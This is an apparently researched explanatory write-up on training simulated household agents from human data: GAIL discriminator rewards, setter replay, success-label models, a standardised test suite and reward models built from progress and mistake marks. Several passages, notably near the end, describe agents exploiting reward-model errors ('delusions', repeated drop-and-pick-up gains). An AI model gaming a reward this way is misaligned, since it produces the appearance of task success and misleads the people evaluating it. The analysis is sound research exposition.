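GAIL trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell recordings of people from recordings of the agent. In the Playroom, the discriminator takes in the instruction and about one second of video from the solver's viewpoint, and outputs a probability D that the solver is a person. The agent's reward at each step is

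r = −ln(1 − D).

The reward is 0.11 when D is 0.1, 0.69 when D is 0.5, and 2.30 when D is 0.9. The agent gets more reward for reaching situations similar to those people reach, including by recovering from its own mistakes. The discriminator keeps training on the agent's latest attempts, so behaviour that once passed as human may later be detected. In theory, the process ends when the agent reaches each situation as often as people do, and the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5.

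This reward doesn't refer to success, but it works as a rough substitute for a measure of success because solvers usually do what the setter asked. After the instruction "take the white robot and place it on the bed", people tend to be holding a white robot and heading for a bed. In one example, the discriminator gave an agent high rewards around the moments when it found the white robot and put it on the bed. The discriminator gave little reward for the same video when the researchers changed "white" to "red" in the instruction.

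A network could also learn to recognise people by irrelevant details, such as a patch of colour that appears in one recording. To discourage this, Abramson and colleagues randomly cropped, rotated and distorted the images. They also trained the discriminator to reject swapped instructions, as LOReL's classifier does, and weighted this task a hundred times as heavily as telling people from agents. They trained the policy network on the same matching task and, using answers from the simulator, on identifying which coloured objects were in view.

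The first test of these methods used a single task, putting a named object on a bed, with 40,498 successful human games to learn from. An agent trained with the discriminator's reward but no cloning never improved on its random starting point. Cloning alone produced an agent that put objects on the bed but seemed to choose them at random. The best agent combined cloning, the discriminator and the extra tasks. The failure without cloning supports the argument for imitation first, because even a reward computed automatically for every episode did not help an agent that began with random actions.

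The full set of games gave a similar result on the scripted tasks. Each row of the table adds one ingredient to the row above, except the last, which gives people's scores. The final ingredient, setter replay, supplies the agent with instructions.

| Training | Go | Lift | Put near | Name colour | In the room? | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 35% | 13% | 14% | 18% | 59% | 27% |
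| + extra tasks | 47% | 55% | 19% | 43% | 69% | 34% |
| + discriminator | 64% | 76% | 32% | 47% | 61% | 32% |
| + setter replay | 69% | 79% | 37% | 57% | 72% | 28% |
| People | 84% | 93% | 65% | 73% | 80% | 85% |

The discriminator clearly helped with movement, but its effect on questions was mixed, and no method improved counting much. Annotators ranked the four agents in the same order, and success rates rose from 20% for cloning alone to 57% for the full method. At a 57% success rate, a yes-or-no label has an entropy of 0.99 bits, so this agent was in the range where human feedback is most informative.

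The agents trained with the discriminator were better at the tasks but worse at predicting what people would do next in unseen recordings, so accuracy at predicting each action is evidently not a reliable measure of task performance.

The discriminator can misjudge success. One second of video may not show whether the solver finished a task with several parts, and the discriminator learns from whatever people did, including their failures.

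### Learned setters and recorded ones

An agent that practises without people needs a source of instructions. Abramson and colleagues trained a single network to play both roles, acting as setter when it received a prompt and otherwise as solver. During practice, one copy explored the room and typed an instruction, and another tried to carry it out. Only the solver received rewards, while the setter learned by behavioural cloning from human setters.

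Early in training, the learned setter often asked for the impossible. When an agent trained only by cloning mentioned a coloured object, that object was in the room 24% of the time. The figure rose to 69% for the best agent, compared with 87% for people. (Nobody reaches 100%, partly because it is reasonable to ask whether a room contains a red train when it doesn't.)

To avoid wasting practice on impossible requests, the researchers used setter replay in half of the practice games. The software rebuilds the room from a recorded game and replays everything the human setter did, step by step, while the agent acts freely as the solver. The agent therefore receives only instructions that a person wrote for that room.

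But a recording can't respond to the agent. If a setter typed "put the ball in the box" in a room with a white ball and a red one, a solver might ask which ball. The recorded setter can't answer, so the agent can't learn that asking is useful. DeepMind's later annotators were told to mark such questions as progress. The recorded setter may also get in the agent's way or disturb objects it needs, and can only repeat instructions that people have already given. For a physical robot, someone would have to reset the room before each replay.

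*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared replay with learned setters again, this time using a reward model trained on people's marks of progress. Agents that practised with learned setters did as well as those that practised with replay in live games and on ordinary test scenarios, but worse on scenarios drawn from games in which people had deliberately challenged the agent. The setters had learned to imitate typical human instructions, so the agents may have had too little practice on hard ones.

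DeepMind kept the two-player format for SIMA, its project on video games. Slides for a 2024 SIMA talk at the University of Edinburgh list setter-solver sessions as one of two ways of collecting data. In *SIMA 2*, a Gemini model can also set the tasks when the agent teaches itself new skills, and another Gemini model scores the agent's attempts.

### What more recordings add

Abramson and colleagues trained agents on random samples of the games, ranging from about 34,000 games to the full set of about 548,000. Each doubling of the number of games raised the average score on the scripted tasks by roughly the same amount. On instruction-following tasks, the gains were larger for agents that also trained with the discriminator.

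When each doubling of the data brings the same gain, early gains take little new data, but each one takes twice as much as the last. The 610,608 games took about 18,700 hours of players' time, not counting breaks between games. If the trend held, the next gain of the same size would take another 18,700 hours, and the one after that about 37,000. MIA's developers also saw improvement with more data, including in people's ratings of live games, and concluded that they still had too few recordings.

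Recordings of one kind of task also help agents learn others. About 73,000 games had instructions containing "put", "place" or "position". An agent trained on an eighth of these and all the other games reached 60% of the full-data score at putting one object near another, while an agent trained on that eighth alone reached 7%. The first agent also did better than one trained only on the full 73,000, presumably because finding, recognising and picking up objects are much the same whatever the instruction.

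The researchers also tested whether an agent could handle a combination it had never come across. They picked orange ducks at random as the combination and removed every game with an orange duck anywhere in the room, about 23,000 games. They also kept orange ducks out of the agent's practice rooms, but left in other orange objects and ducks of other colours. They then asked the agent to lift an orange duck in rooms that also held ducks of other colours, and to name the colour of an orange duck. It did almost as well as an agent whose training had included orange ducks.

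That agent had already learned "orange" and "duck" separately. A word that never appears in the recordings is harder, and MIA needed new demonstrations to learn one. It could not follow an instruction to clear a table until it was trained on recordings of people clearing surfaces. About an hour of these brought it close to its best performance. Learning a new object, a drum, took less than twelve hours of recordings.

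## Labelling whole episodes as success or failure and training a model on the labels

A recording of an instruction game shows what the setter asked for and what the solver did, but someone has to judge whether the solver succeeded. Abramson and colleagues had raters watch recordings of people and agents and label each episode a success or failure. The researchers used the labels to compare their agents, then trained a network to predict the labels of episodes that nobody had watched.

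### Marking the moment of success

The rater watches from the solver's viewpoint and reads the messages both players typed, but doesn't see the setter's prompt. A strip below the picture represents the length of the clip. Moving the mouse along it moves the video forwards or backwards, so the rater can skip a long walk across the room and go straight to the moment when the solver picks something up. If the solver succeeded, the rater marks the moment of success by drawing a small spike into the green band along the top of the strip; otherwise, the rater leaves the band empty.

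The tool came from an earlier DeepMind project that needed more detail than a yes or no. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019), a robot arm lifted and stacked small objects. Annotators drew a curve under the whole video, and its height, from 0 to 1, showed how close the robot seemed to be to finishing its task. The green band was for frames in which it had finished. Annotators drew while sweeping through the video, so one person could label hundreds of frames a minute.

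The annotators largely agreed on which moments of an episode were better than others, but they often used different scales. One person might draw a firm grasp at 0.3 and another at 0.6. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained their reward model to order an episode's frames correctly instead of reproducing the heights the annotators drew. If one frame's height exceeded another's by more than 0.2, training pushed the model's output for the better frame at least 0.1 above its output for the worse one. Another part of the loss, for success itself, pushed the output above 0.9 for frames drawn higher than 0.85 and below 0.7 for frames drawn lower than 0.85. With 1,201 sketched episodes and many more recordings that the reward model scored automatically, the robot learned to stack a green block on a red one in 60% of trials.

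Abramson and colleagues tried graded curves in the Playroom but gave them up because raters took a long time to draw them and the curves were hard to keep consistent across raters and kinds of instruction. Cabi and colleagues had less trouble with consistency because each of their reward models covered a single task. In the Playroom, a rater would have to decide whether putting two of three toys in a row should get the same height on the curve as carrying a mug halfway across the room. A single spike avoids that decision and still records when the solver succeeded, which proved useful in training.

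### Trimming the clips

Long clips slowed the raters down and demanded more concentration, so Abramson and colleagues cut each episode before showing it. A clip for judging the solver:

- starts at the setter's first message, because until then the solver has nothing to do;
- ends five seconds after the solver's first message, if the solver types one;
- lasts 60 seconds at most.

Both time limits came from games between people. More than 95% of those games ended within 60 seconds of the instruction, and when the solver typed something, more than 95% ended within five seconds of that.

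The cuts also affect what counts as success. Only the first answer counts, so a solver that types "two" and then corrects it to "three" fails. A solver that asks which ball the setter means will usually fail too, because the clip stops five seconds after the question. An agent that delivers the right object after 70 seconds gets no credit, although the setter might have been happy to wait. These rules suit short, clear requests, which make up most of the Playroom games, but they would work poorly for teaching an agent to hold a conversation.

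Raters also labelled setters. They saw the prompt and watched from the setter's viewpoint until the first message, for at most 75 seconds. They then decided whether the instruction fitted both the prompt and what the setter had seen. A setter who asked for a blue teddy bear without looking around the room failed, even if the room contained one.

### How often the 2020 agents succeeded

To compare agents as solvers, Abramson and colleagues used setter replay on recorded games held out of training. They excluded two prompts that depend on a live partner, one of which asked the solver to hand something over. Raters labelled about 10,000 episodes for each agent. In a further test, each agent played both roles, and an episode counted as a success only if both the instruction and the response passed.

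| Training | Success as solver | Success in both roles |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 20% | 10% |
| + extra tasks | 37% | 24% |
| + discriminator | 47% | 34% |
| + setter replay | 57% | 40% |
| People | Over 90% | – |

A cloned agent that received no images succeeded as a solver in 2% of episodes, so raters passed few episodes by accident. The same agent gave acceptable instructions 18% of the time, because a setter can often name something plausible without looking.

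Replayed setters can't react to the agent, so these rates might have differed in live play. The researchers therefore had people play as setters with four of the agents, and raters labelled 27,895 of these games afterwards with the same tool. The best agent succeeded in 59% of live games (60% for instructions and 57% for questions). The other agents' live rates were also close to their rates in recordings, and the agents ranked in the same order. Abramson and colleagues suggest that the best agent did slightly better live because a person can step out of its way. For short tasks like these, labelling recordings gives nearly the same success rates as live play, and raters can fast-forward through recordings.

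A success rate also depends on how hard the tasks are and how strict the raters are. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), a paper on the video-game project SIMA, judges passed only 60% of attempts by human players. The judges did not know they were watching people, and they failed some players for first doing something unnecessary, such as opening a starship's menu when told to recharge the mining beam. The SIMA agent passed 34% of the time, and an agent that received no instructions passed 11% of the time. Although 34% is much lower than the Playroom agent's 57%, each is roughly three-fifths of what people scored under the same rules. Disagreement between judges on ambiguous tasks may also make a score of 100% unattainable.

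In *SIMA 2*, a program scored an attempt when the researchers could read the outcome from the game's internal state or from text on the screen. Human raters still scored the remaining tasks by watching the video.

### Training a network to predict the label

Labels for one agent can't be reused for the next, so each new agent needs ten thousand new labels, which is a lot of work. Abramson and colleagues therefore trained a success model, which they called an evaluation model, to predict what raters would decide. They trained it only on games between people, and their main version covered instructions but not questions.

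The model works as follows:

1. Software picks 32 frames at equal intervals, from the moment of the instruction to the end of the episode.
2. An image network turns each frame into a list of 512 numbers, and a learned table does the same for each word that the players typed.
3. A transformer, a type of network that relates every item in a sequence to every other, combines the frames and the words.
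4. A smaller network turns the result into one number between 0 and 1, which rises with the estimated chance of success.

The training target, *y*, is the majority label. It is 1 if most of the raters who watched the episode marked a success, and 0 if most did not or if they were tied. Writing τ for the frames and words of an episode and r(τ) for the model's output, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

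L = −E[y ln r(τ) + (1 − y) ln(1 − r(τ))].

If the model outputs 0.9 for an episode that succeeded, the loss is 0.11. If the episode failed, the loss for the same output is 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign on the second term. That version would reward the model for calling failures successes, so it must be a misprint.)

The main difficulty was a shortage of failures, because people succeeded in 93.27% of games. Abramson and colleagues put equal numbers of successes and failures in each batch of 32 training episodes, so each failure appeared about 14 times as often as each success.

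Because of this balancing, an output of 0.5 means that the evidence in the video favours neither success nor failure. Most attempts in ordinary games between people succeed, so an episode from those games with an output of 0.5 would have about a 93% chance of being a success. The researchers therefore used human games that the model had not trained on to choose a cut-off for turning outputs into labels.

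Repeating the same failures doesn't add new ones, so the researchers also trained the model to match instructions to videos. They gave half of the successful episodes in each batch instructions from other episodes and trained the model to detect the swap. They used only successes because a failed episode doesn't match its own instruction either. Adding these mismatched pairs improved the score they used to choose between models by 3.38%.

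That score was the average of the model's balanced accuracy on people's games and its balanced accuracy on games by two earlier agents, one weak and one strong. Abramson and colleagues used the score to choose among eleven versions of the model and to decide when to stop training. The model was trained only on people's games, but labels on agents' games influenced which version they kept.

### Accurate averages from unreliable labels

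The finished model reached a balanced accuracy of 82.17% on games played by people, but only 62.47% on games played by the best agent. Guessing would give 50%. Individual human raters averaged about 90% on a mix of games played by people and agents.

Yet the model was very good at estimating how often each agent succeeded. The researchers plotted its estimated success rates for a wide range of agents against the rates from human labels. The points fell close to the line where the two rates are equal, with an R² of 0.923, which means the line accounted for about 92% of the differences between agents.

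Both results are possible because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Suppose an agent plays 1,000 games and succeeds in 570. The invented counts below give a balanced accuracy of 62.5%, almost exactly the model's figure for the best agent.

| | Model outputs success | Model outputs failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters marked success | 386 | 184 | 570 |
| Raters marked failure | 184 | 246 | 430 |
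| Total | 570 | 430 | 1,000 |

The model mislabels 368 of the 1,000 games, but its estimate of the success rate is exactly right because it labels 184 successes as failures and 184 failures as successes.

There is more to this than luck with one agent. If *p* is an agent's real success rate, *a* the share of successes that the model accepts, and *b* the share of failures that it accepts, the estimated success rate is

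ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p.

As long as *a* is larger than *b*, and both are the same for every agent, the estimate rises with the real success rate, so even a poor model can rank the agents correctly, given enough games. But the estimates would be too close together. Balanced accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2, so if it is 62.5%, *a* − *b* is 0.25. Raising the real success rate by 20 percentage points would then raise the estimate by only five points.

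The estimates were not squeezed together like this, possibly because the model accepted failures as successes more often when they came from better agents. If its balanced accuracy was 62.5% for every agent, then to match the real success rates it would have to accept 15% of the failures of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, and 43% of the failures of one that succeeds 57% of the time. That is plausible, because Abramson and colleagues noticed that when their best agent failed, it often did something close to what the setter had asked. An agent that walks straight to a toy and lifts it looks competent, even if the toy is the wrong colour. The model may have been responding partly to that general competence, which would help it rank agents but not tell one agent's successes from its failures.

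Reinforcement learning needs that distinction, so accurate averages over thousands of games don't help. If the labels from the model in the example were used as rewards of 1 or 0, successes would earn 0.68 on average and failures 0.43. That difference of 0.25 is a quarter of what correct labels would give. An agent could still learn from such a reward if the errors were random, but it would need many more attempts.

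The errors are unlikely to be random, however. A network gives similar outputs for similar videos, so if it labels one attempt a success when the wrong toy ends up in the air, it will probably do the same for others like it. Training would then give the agent no incentive to look for the right toy. Cabi and colleagues found that their robot's early policies often exploited "delusions", their term for unwanted behaviours to which the reward model gave high scores. An annotator sketched rewards for some of these episodes, and the researchers retrained first the reward model and then the policy. They typically did this two or three times for each task. Abramson and colleagues used their model only to evaluate agents, and left training agents with it to future work.

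Questions were harder for the model than instructions because it had to combine the question, the video and the answer. An early version for questions ranked the agents nearly correctly, but its balanced accuracy was much worse and its estimated success rates were too high. Abramson and colleagues attribute this to the small number of wrong answers in people's games.

### When success comes early

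Part of the drop from 82% to 62% probably comes from how the games ended. In games between people, the setter stops once they are satisfied, so success usually comes just before the end of the recording. With a replayed setter, nobody stops the game, so it runs for the full two minutes. Success therefore tends to come early in the recording, and the agent then has time to wander off or pick the object up again.

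A model trained on people's games can do well by relying mainly on the last few frames. If the final frame shows a white robot on a bed, the solver has probably put it there. But in an agent's game, the final frame might show a bare wall even though the robot landed on the bed a minute earlier.

The frames are also further apart. People take an average of 28 seconds per instruction, so 32 frames give the model a picture about every 0.9 seconds. If an agent's game runs for 94 seconds after the instruction, the frames are about three seconds apart, and the model could miss an object that the agent lifts and immediately drops.

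To deal with this, Abramson and colleagues trained another version of the model with an extra output that predicted the frame in which success occurred, using the median of the raters' marks as the target. It predicted the moment of success well in people's games and partly adjusted to the earlier successes in agents' games. Its overall score was 75.84%, against 76.08% for the main model, and it did better than the main model on some agents. But this version used a different type of network, without a transformer, so the scores don't show how much the extra output contributed. The researchers suspected that adding the output to the transformer would work better still, but did not try it.

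### The Standardised Test Suite

For their next agents, DeepMind's researchers went back to human labels and looked for a way to collect them that took less human time. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, setters played with MIA live and then judged whether it had succeeded. MIA succeeded in over 70% of these interactions, about three-quarters of the rate for people. A setter knows what the instruction was supposed to mean, while a rater watching later has to guess. But live testing was slow, and no two agents got the same instructions. An average live test took about 2,200 five-minute episodes, or 183 hours of setters' time, for one agent.

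Programmed checks were faster but unreliable. Later correcting the check for the counting task could change an agent's score by up to 30%.

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* introduced a compromise called the Standardised Test Suite. It gives every agent the same situations, taken from recordings of people, and leaves the judging to human annotators:

1. Researchers choose scenarios from games that they have kept out of training. The original suite had 16 categories, such as lifting objects or answering yes-or-no questions, with ten scenarios in each, from easy to hard.
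2. Software recreates the house from the recording and replays the game up to a takeover point, often the moment when the instruction arrives. Until then, the agent receives what the human solver saw, and the software makes it repeat that person's actions.
3. At the takeover point, the agent begins to choose its own actions and continues for a fixed time.
4. The software runs every scenario ten times, because the agent picks its actions partly at random. This gives 1,600 recordings per agent.
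5. Annotators watch the recordings and place one marker at the first success or the first failure, whichever comes earlier.

The agent's score is the share of recordings that annotators mark as successes. One scenario's instruction was to use a pillow to touch the candle to the right of a yellow candle. One agent picked up the pillow and touched the correct candle. Another picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it, which was wrong but clearly related to the instruction.

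The suite took less than a sixth as much human time as live testing. If a live test takes 183 hours, the suite takes about 30 hours per agent, or a little over a minute per recording. With a quarter fewer annotators, the team could test 5.5 times as many agents a month, and it had evaluated more than 500 by the time of the paper. The suite also works for agents that are too slow for live play, since nobody has to wait while the agent computes its next action. It was the only way to test the team's largest agent with human judges.

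Human judgements of recordings from this suite had a rank correlation of 0.81 with live results, compared with 0.64 for scripted tasks and 0.46 for a second automatic measure, how well agents predicted people's actions. The significance levels reported for the two automatic measures imply that the comparison included only about 19 agents, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.64 could be partly chance. Some gap in this direction would be expected, though, because the suite and live testing both rely on people to judge how agents handle fairly natural requests.

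Running each scenario ten times mainly averages out the randomness in an agent's choice of actions. If the 1,600 results were independent, an agent scoring 50% would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. But ten attempts at lifting the same object are weaker evidence of an agent's general ability than single attempts at ten different tasks. This matters more for predicting how an agent will handle instructions outside the suite than for comparing two agents on the same 160 scenarios.

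People averaged about 73% on the suite, partly because they made mistakes and partly because some annotators were strict or mistaken. Experts came close to 100%, so an agent that matches the average person could still improve a lot. Lucky guesses can also inflate the overall score. An agent without vision did reasonably well on questions, some of which have only two likely answers, but failed almost completely at following instructions.

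The method depends on restoring a scene exactly, which is easy enough in a simulator but probably impossible in a real kitchen. The setter also stands still after the takeover point, so the suite can't test whether an agent can hand someone an object or use a reply.

A fixed set of scenarios becomes less informative as agents improve, and the best agents soon reached the average human score. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used 162 new scenarios from games in which people were told to give the agent instructions they thought it would struggle with.

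Annotators still had to label every new agent's recordings. The team was exploring models that could predict the labels for scenarios already in the suite. Such a model would only have to get each agent's average label right to rank the agents.

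## Marking progress and mistakes over time and training an agent on the marks

Training an agent requires a reward that is accurate for individual attempts, and ideally for moments within an attempt, whereas ranking agents requires only accurate averages. To get such a reward, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team had people mark the points in a recording where the agent came closer to its goal or made a mistake. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains how the team turned these marks into a reward and used it to improve MIA, an agent it had trained to imitate people recorded in the Playhouse.

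### Two moments instead of two episodes

Developers of language models often collect feedback as comparisons. For example, the model writes two summaries of the same text, and a person picks the better one. Annotators don't have to agree on a scale, so it doesn't matter if one would score a summary 0.3 and another would score it 0.6.

Two Playhouse episodes are much harder to compare. One setter might ask for a row of yellow fruit, while another, in a house with a different layout, might ask what colour a rack is, and both then make further requests. An annotator asked which episode went better would have to weigh a crooked row of fruit against a correct answer. Researchers could start both episodes from the same recorded scene, as the Standardised Test Suite does, but after five minutes the two would have little in common. If one agent brings the wrong fruit, the setter's next message will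 probably be about that mistake. With a physical robot, someone would also have to put every object back between attempts to recreate the starting scene.

Two moments in a single episode share a room, a setter and usually an instruction. DeepMind's team therefore asked annotators only to mark when things got better or worse, which they could do without thinking of it as a comparison. The team interpreted a positive mark as a preference for the moment after it over the moment before it, and a negative mark as the opposite preference.

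### What the annotators marked

Annotators scanned through the recordings in much the same way as the Playroom raters. They clicked to place a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or came closer to completing it. A negative mark meant that the solver had made a clear mistake or done something irrelevant. The team illustrated this with an instruction to put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom:

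| Mark as progress | Mark as a mistake |
|---|---|
| Picking up the orange duck | Picking up something else |
| Moving into the bedroom | Wandering into a different room |
| Placing the duck on the shelf | Placing the duck anywhere else |
| | Saying words unrelated to the instruction |
| | Knocking over other objects |

A success label would not include the last item, because if the duck ends up on the shelf and a lamp ends up on the floor, the agent has still done what the setter asked. Annotators also marked everything the solver typed as positive if it was a correct answer or a relevant question, and negative otherwise.

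The team collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per five-minute episode or one every 21 seconds. Most episodes had a single annotator (the average was 1.2), so there was usually no second annotator to correct a careless mark.

People's games go well for long stretches, so feedback on those games alone would be mostly positive. The team therefore included games in which people gave instructions to MIA, and others in which a second person watched from the agent's viewpoint, took over when it was clearly failing, finished the task and handed back control. During the takeover, the software passed the person's actions to the agent as if they were its own, so its memory stayed consistent with what had happened. These takeover episodes suit a method that compares moments, because the mistake and its correction appear in the same recording.

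### The inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model

The team's reward model outputs a number for every moment of an episode, called the utility, *U*. It depends on everything the solver has seen, and everything both players have typed, up to that moment. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula that converts a difference in utility into the probability of a preference. If U₁ is the utility at one moment and U₂ the utility at a later one, a person prefers the later moment with probability

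σ(U₂ − U₁) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U₂ − U₁))).

The probability is 50% if the utilities are equal and 69% if the later one is higher by 0.8. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual preference. The team called the result the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model, borrowing the first word from economists' term for choices between outcomes at different times. For each pair of moments in an episode, the loss is:

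- −ln σ(U₂ − U₁) if there are only positive marks between them;
- −ln σ(U₁ − U₂) if there are only negative marks;
- C(U₂ − U₁)² if there are no marks, where the constant C sets how much unmarked stretches count.

Training skips pairs of moments with both progress and mistake marks between them, since the marks don't show whether the progress outweighed the mistakes. The rule for unmarked stretches keeps the utility flat when nothing noteworthy happens. Without it, the network could start raising the utility long before the agent reached the tissue roll it was supposed to pick up.

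(These rules come from the algorithm in the paper's appendix. The equation in the main text leaves out the unmarked stretches. It also has no lower limit, so a network minimising it could keep improving its score by moving the utilities ever further apart.)

In one of the team's episodes, the setter asked the agent to take the tissue roll and put it in the bathtub. Suppose the agent picks up the roll, drops it, picks it up again, carries it to the bathtub and puts it in. An annotator gives the drop a negative mark and both pick-ups and the final placement positive ones. Suppose also that the model's utility is 0 when the instruction arrives, 0.8 after the first pick-up, 0.1 after the drop, 0.9 after the second pick-up, 1.0 on arrival at the bathtub and 2.0 at the end. Some of the resulting losses are:

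| From | To | Marks between | Change in utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | First pick-up | One positive | +0.8 | 0.37 |
| First pick-up | Drop | One negative | −0.7 | 0.40 |
| Instruction | Drop | One of each | +0.1 | Skipped |
| Second pick-up | Arrival at the bathtub | None | +0.1 | 0.01 × C |
| Drop | Roll in the bathtub | Two positive | +1.9 | 0.14 |

If the utility had stayed the same across the first pick-up, the loss for that stretch would have been 0.69, and if it had fallen by 0.8, the loss would have been 1.17. Training uses every pair of moments, so the exact position of a mark matters little. A click that comes a second late still falls between the two moments in nearly every pair that spans the event.

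The size of a rise has a less obvious meaning. Imagine many recordings of similar pick-ups, with a share *p* of the marks on them positive and the rest negative. Ignoring unmarked stretches, the average loss is smallest when σ(U₂ − U₁) = p, which gives

U₂ − U₁ = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The utility rises by 0.8 if 69% of the marks are positive and by 2.2 if 90% are. The rise therefore measures how consistently people regard an event as progress, so an easy first step that everyone recognises can raise the utility as much as finishing the task.

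### From utility to reward

At each step, the agent's reward is the change in utility,

rₜ = U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ),

where xₜ stands for everything observed up to step *t*. In the bathtub episode, the rewards are 0.8, −0.7, 0.8, 0.1 and 1.0, which add up to 2.0, the difference between the final and the first utility. Adding a constant to every utility in an episode would change neither the rewards nor the loss. The model therefore doesn't need to put different episodes on a common scale, and has no reason to learn one.

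Rewarding changes also limits how much an agent can gain by undoing and repeating a step. If picking up the roll earned a fixed bonus, an agent could collect it repeatedly by dropping the roll and picking it up again. Here, each drop takes back most of what the pick-up earned. This protection depends on the quality of the marks. With the numbers above, every extra drop and pick-up would still gain the agent 0.1, and it would gain more if annotators often overlooked drops.

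DeepMind's agent also discounts later rewards, multiplying each one by 0.96 for every step it has to wait. Over a long episode, the discounted total works out as

−U(x₀) + 0.04 × Σ 0.96ᵗ U(xₜ₊₁).

The agent can't change the first term. It maximises the second by raising the utility early and keeping it high, so holding on to the roll gives a higher value than dropping it and picking it up again.

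### Training the agent

The reward model has the same architecture as the agent, plus a small network that outputs the utility, and it started with the weights of a cloned agent. The team trained it on the marks while continuing to train it on two other tasks, predicting people's actions and matching language to images, and gave all three tasks equal weight.

For a third of the episodes, the software also created an artificial failure. In some, it swapped the instruction for a different one, as in LOReL. In others, it replaced the solver's words with words from another episode, so the solver might answer "three beds" when the setter had asked about a ball.

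The agent then practised by setter replay. Half of each training batch came from this practice and half from recordings of people. The agent kept learning from the recordings by behavioural cloning, because otherwise only the reward model would have kept its behaviour sensible. The team also penalised the agent for changes to the timing of its speech, but not for changes to how it moved.

In the team's trial, agents trained with learned setters did as well in live games as those trained by replay. This is mildly reassuring about the reward model, which had learned from episodes with human setters but still provided a useful reward when a network wrote the instructions.

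### Results with people and with scripted checks

People played as setters with the new agent in five-minute episodes, gave 3.5 instructions per episode on average, and judged each attempt. The agent succeeded in 89% of attempts. The paper describes this as 92% of the human level in some places and 93% in others, so people must have succeeded about 96% of the time. The agent did significantly better than one trained by cloning alone and finished sooner, especially when following instructions.

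Cloning stopped helping after about 700,000 updates on Position, a scripted task of putting one object next to another. Adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate, although the agent never received a reward from the script. The agent trained with reinforcement learning beat the cloned agent on all six scripted tasks, and with 71 million parameters it also beat a cloned agent with 165 million. The team trained both kinds of agent at four sizes, from 5 million to 165 million parameters, and training on the marks helped at every size.

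The reward model also reacted sensibly to individual events. When an agent was making a row of yellow fruit, the reward rose as the agent picked up a yellow one and fell as it grabbed a red one. When the researchers replaced a correct answer with wrong ones, the reward turned negative, and it was more negative for nonsense than for plausible mistakes.

For comparison, the team trained agents with reinforcement learning on the six scripted tasks, using the scripts' own rewards. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly on the team's 162 difficult test scenarios. In one scenario, the setter had typed "Lift the red color object which flies in the air in bedroom". The team suspected that the agents could not generalise from the scripts' few fixed sentence patterns to everything people ask for.

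Having only six tasks may explain this better than the use of scripted rewards does. For *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind returned to rewards computed by programs. People placed at random points in video games suggested tasks, and the researchers kept those that a program could check and a person could finish in time. The resulting agent roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate, including on tasks that only human raters could judge, though it also benefited from starting from Gemini. The human judgements that *SIMA 2* describes are success labels and side-by-side comparisons, not progress marks. Many of the judged episodes start from a fixed point in a game with a fixed instruction, which makes them easier to compare than free play in the Playhouse.

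### Predicting the marks directly

The team also built an alternative reward model to predict the marks themselves. At every time step, it estimated the probabilities of a positive mark, a negative mark and no mark. During the agent's practice, the software drew one of the three at random according to these probabilities and gave the agent a reward of 1, −1 or 0.

An agent trained this way did better than the cloned agent but significantly worse than the one trained on utilities, both on the Position task and on the test scenarios. The team called these experiments preliminary and did not establish why it did worse than the utility-trained agent. Timing is a plausible reason, because annotators react at different speeds and a model that predicts the exact step of a click is partly modelling their reaction times. The random draws also add noise to the reward.

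Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, found a similar advantage for comparisons. They used scores that 50 people had given in real time while watching agents learn three games. The scores for similar behaviour varied widely within a session. Ji and Chen attribute this to rising expectations, since an agent may deserve praise for exploring aimlessly when it starts learning but not ten minutes later. They therefore compared only moments within the same five seconds, and treated nearly equal scores as ties. With data from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, a reward model trained on these comparisons produced better agents in all three games than one trained to predict the scores. With data from all 50 people, it produced slightly worse agents in one game. Training a separate model on each person's data and combining the models' votes on each comparison solved that problem.

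Direct prediction can work with a different kind of label. In *ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), people classified short intervals of robot video as progressing, regressing or stagnant. The classifier doesn't have to predict when someone will click, and annotators choose "stagnant" deliberately, whereas an unmarked stretch in DeepMind's data may only mean that the annotator wasn't paying attention. An annotator could label 250 samples this way in an eight-hour shift, compared with 100 when marking where each subtask began and ended.

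Mao and colleagues used the predicted labels to give more weight to productive moments in behavioural cloning. Their two-armed robot then folded a towel and put it in a box in 99.4% of trials, compared with 62.1% for ordinary cloning. Part of that gain came from a better weighting method. When both systems used the same weighting method, theirs succeeded in 92.3% of trials and a competing system based on subtasks succeeded in 78.5%. All the results come from this one task.

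### Why the marks go out of date

DeepMind's reward model learned from recordings of people and of MIA, so its scores are unreliable for behaviour unlike either. Reinforcement learning favours the behaviour that scores highest, even when the score is wrong. The team concluded that rewards learned from people are local, meaning reliable only for behaviour close to the current policy, and that annotation has to continue as the agent changes. Continued cloning probably delays the problem by keeping the agent close to what people do.

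To see whether fresh annotation would help, the team ran two rounds on a single kind of task, building a tower:

1. People asked the cloned agent to build towers in 55,000 episodes, choosing their own objects and places.
2. Annotators marked the episodes, and the team trained a reward model and then a new agent on the marks.
3. People asked the new agent to build towers in another 66,000 episodes, which annotators also marked.
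4. The team trained a second reward model on both sets of episodes, and a second agent on its rewards.

Each agent built towers more successfully than the one before, and the second agent scored higher than the average person on a test suite made for this task.

The rounds show that repeating the whole cycle can help, but they aren't a clean test of locality, because the second reward model had more than twice as many recordings as well as fresh ones. A fair comparison would have added another 66,000 episodes of the *cloned* agent and trained a third agent on those. The amount of data used is also discouraging, as the 121,000 tower episodes are a third as many as in the team's whole general data set.

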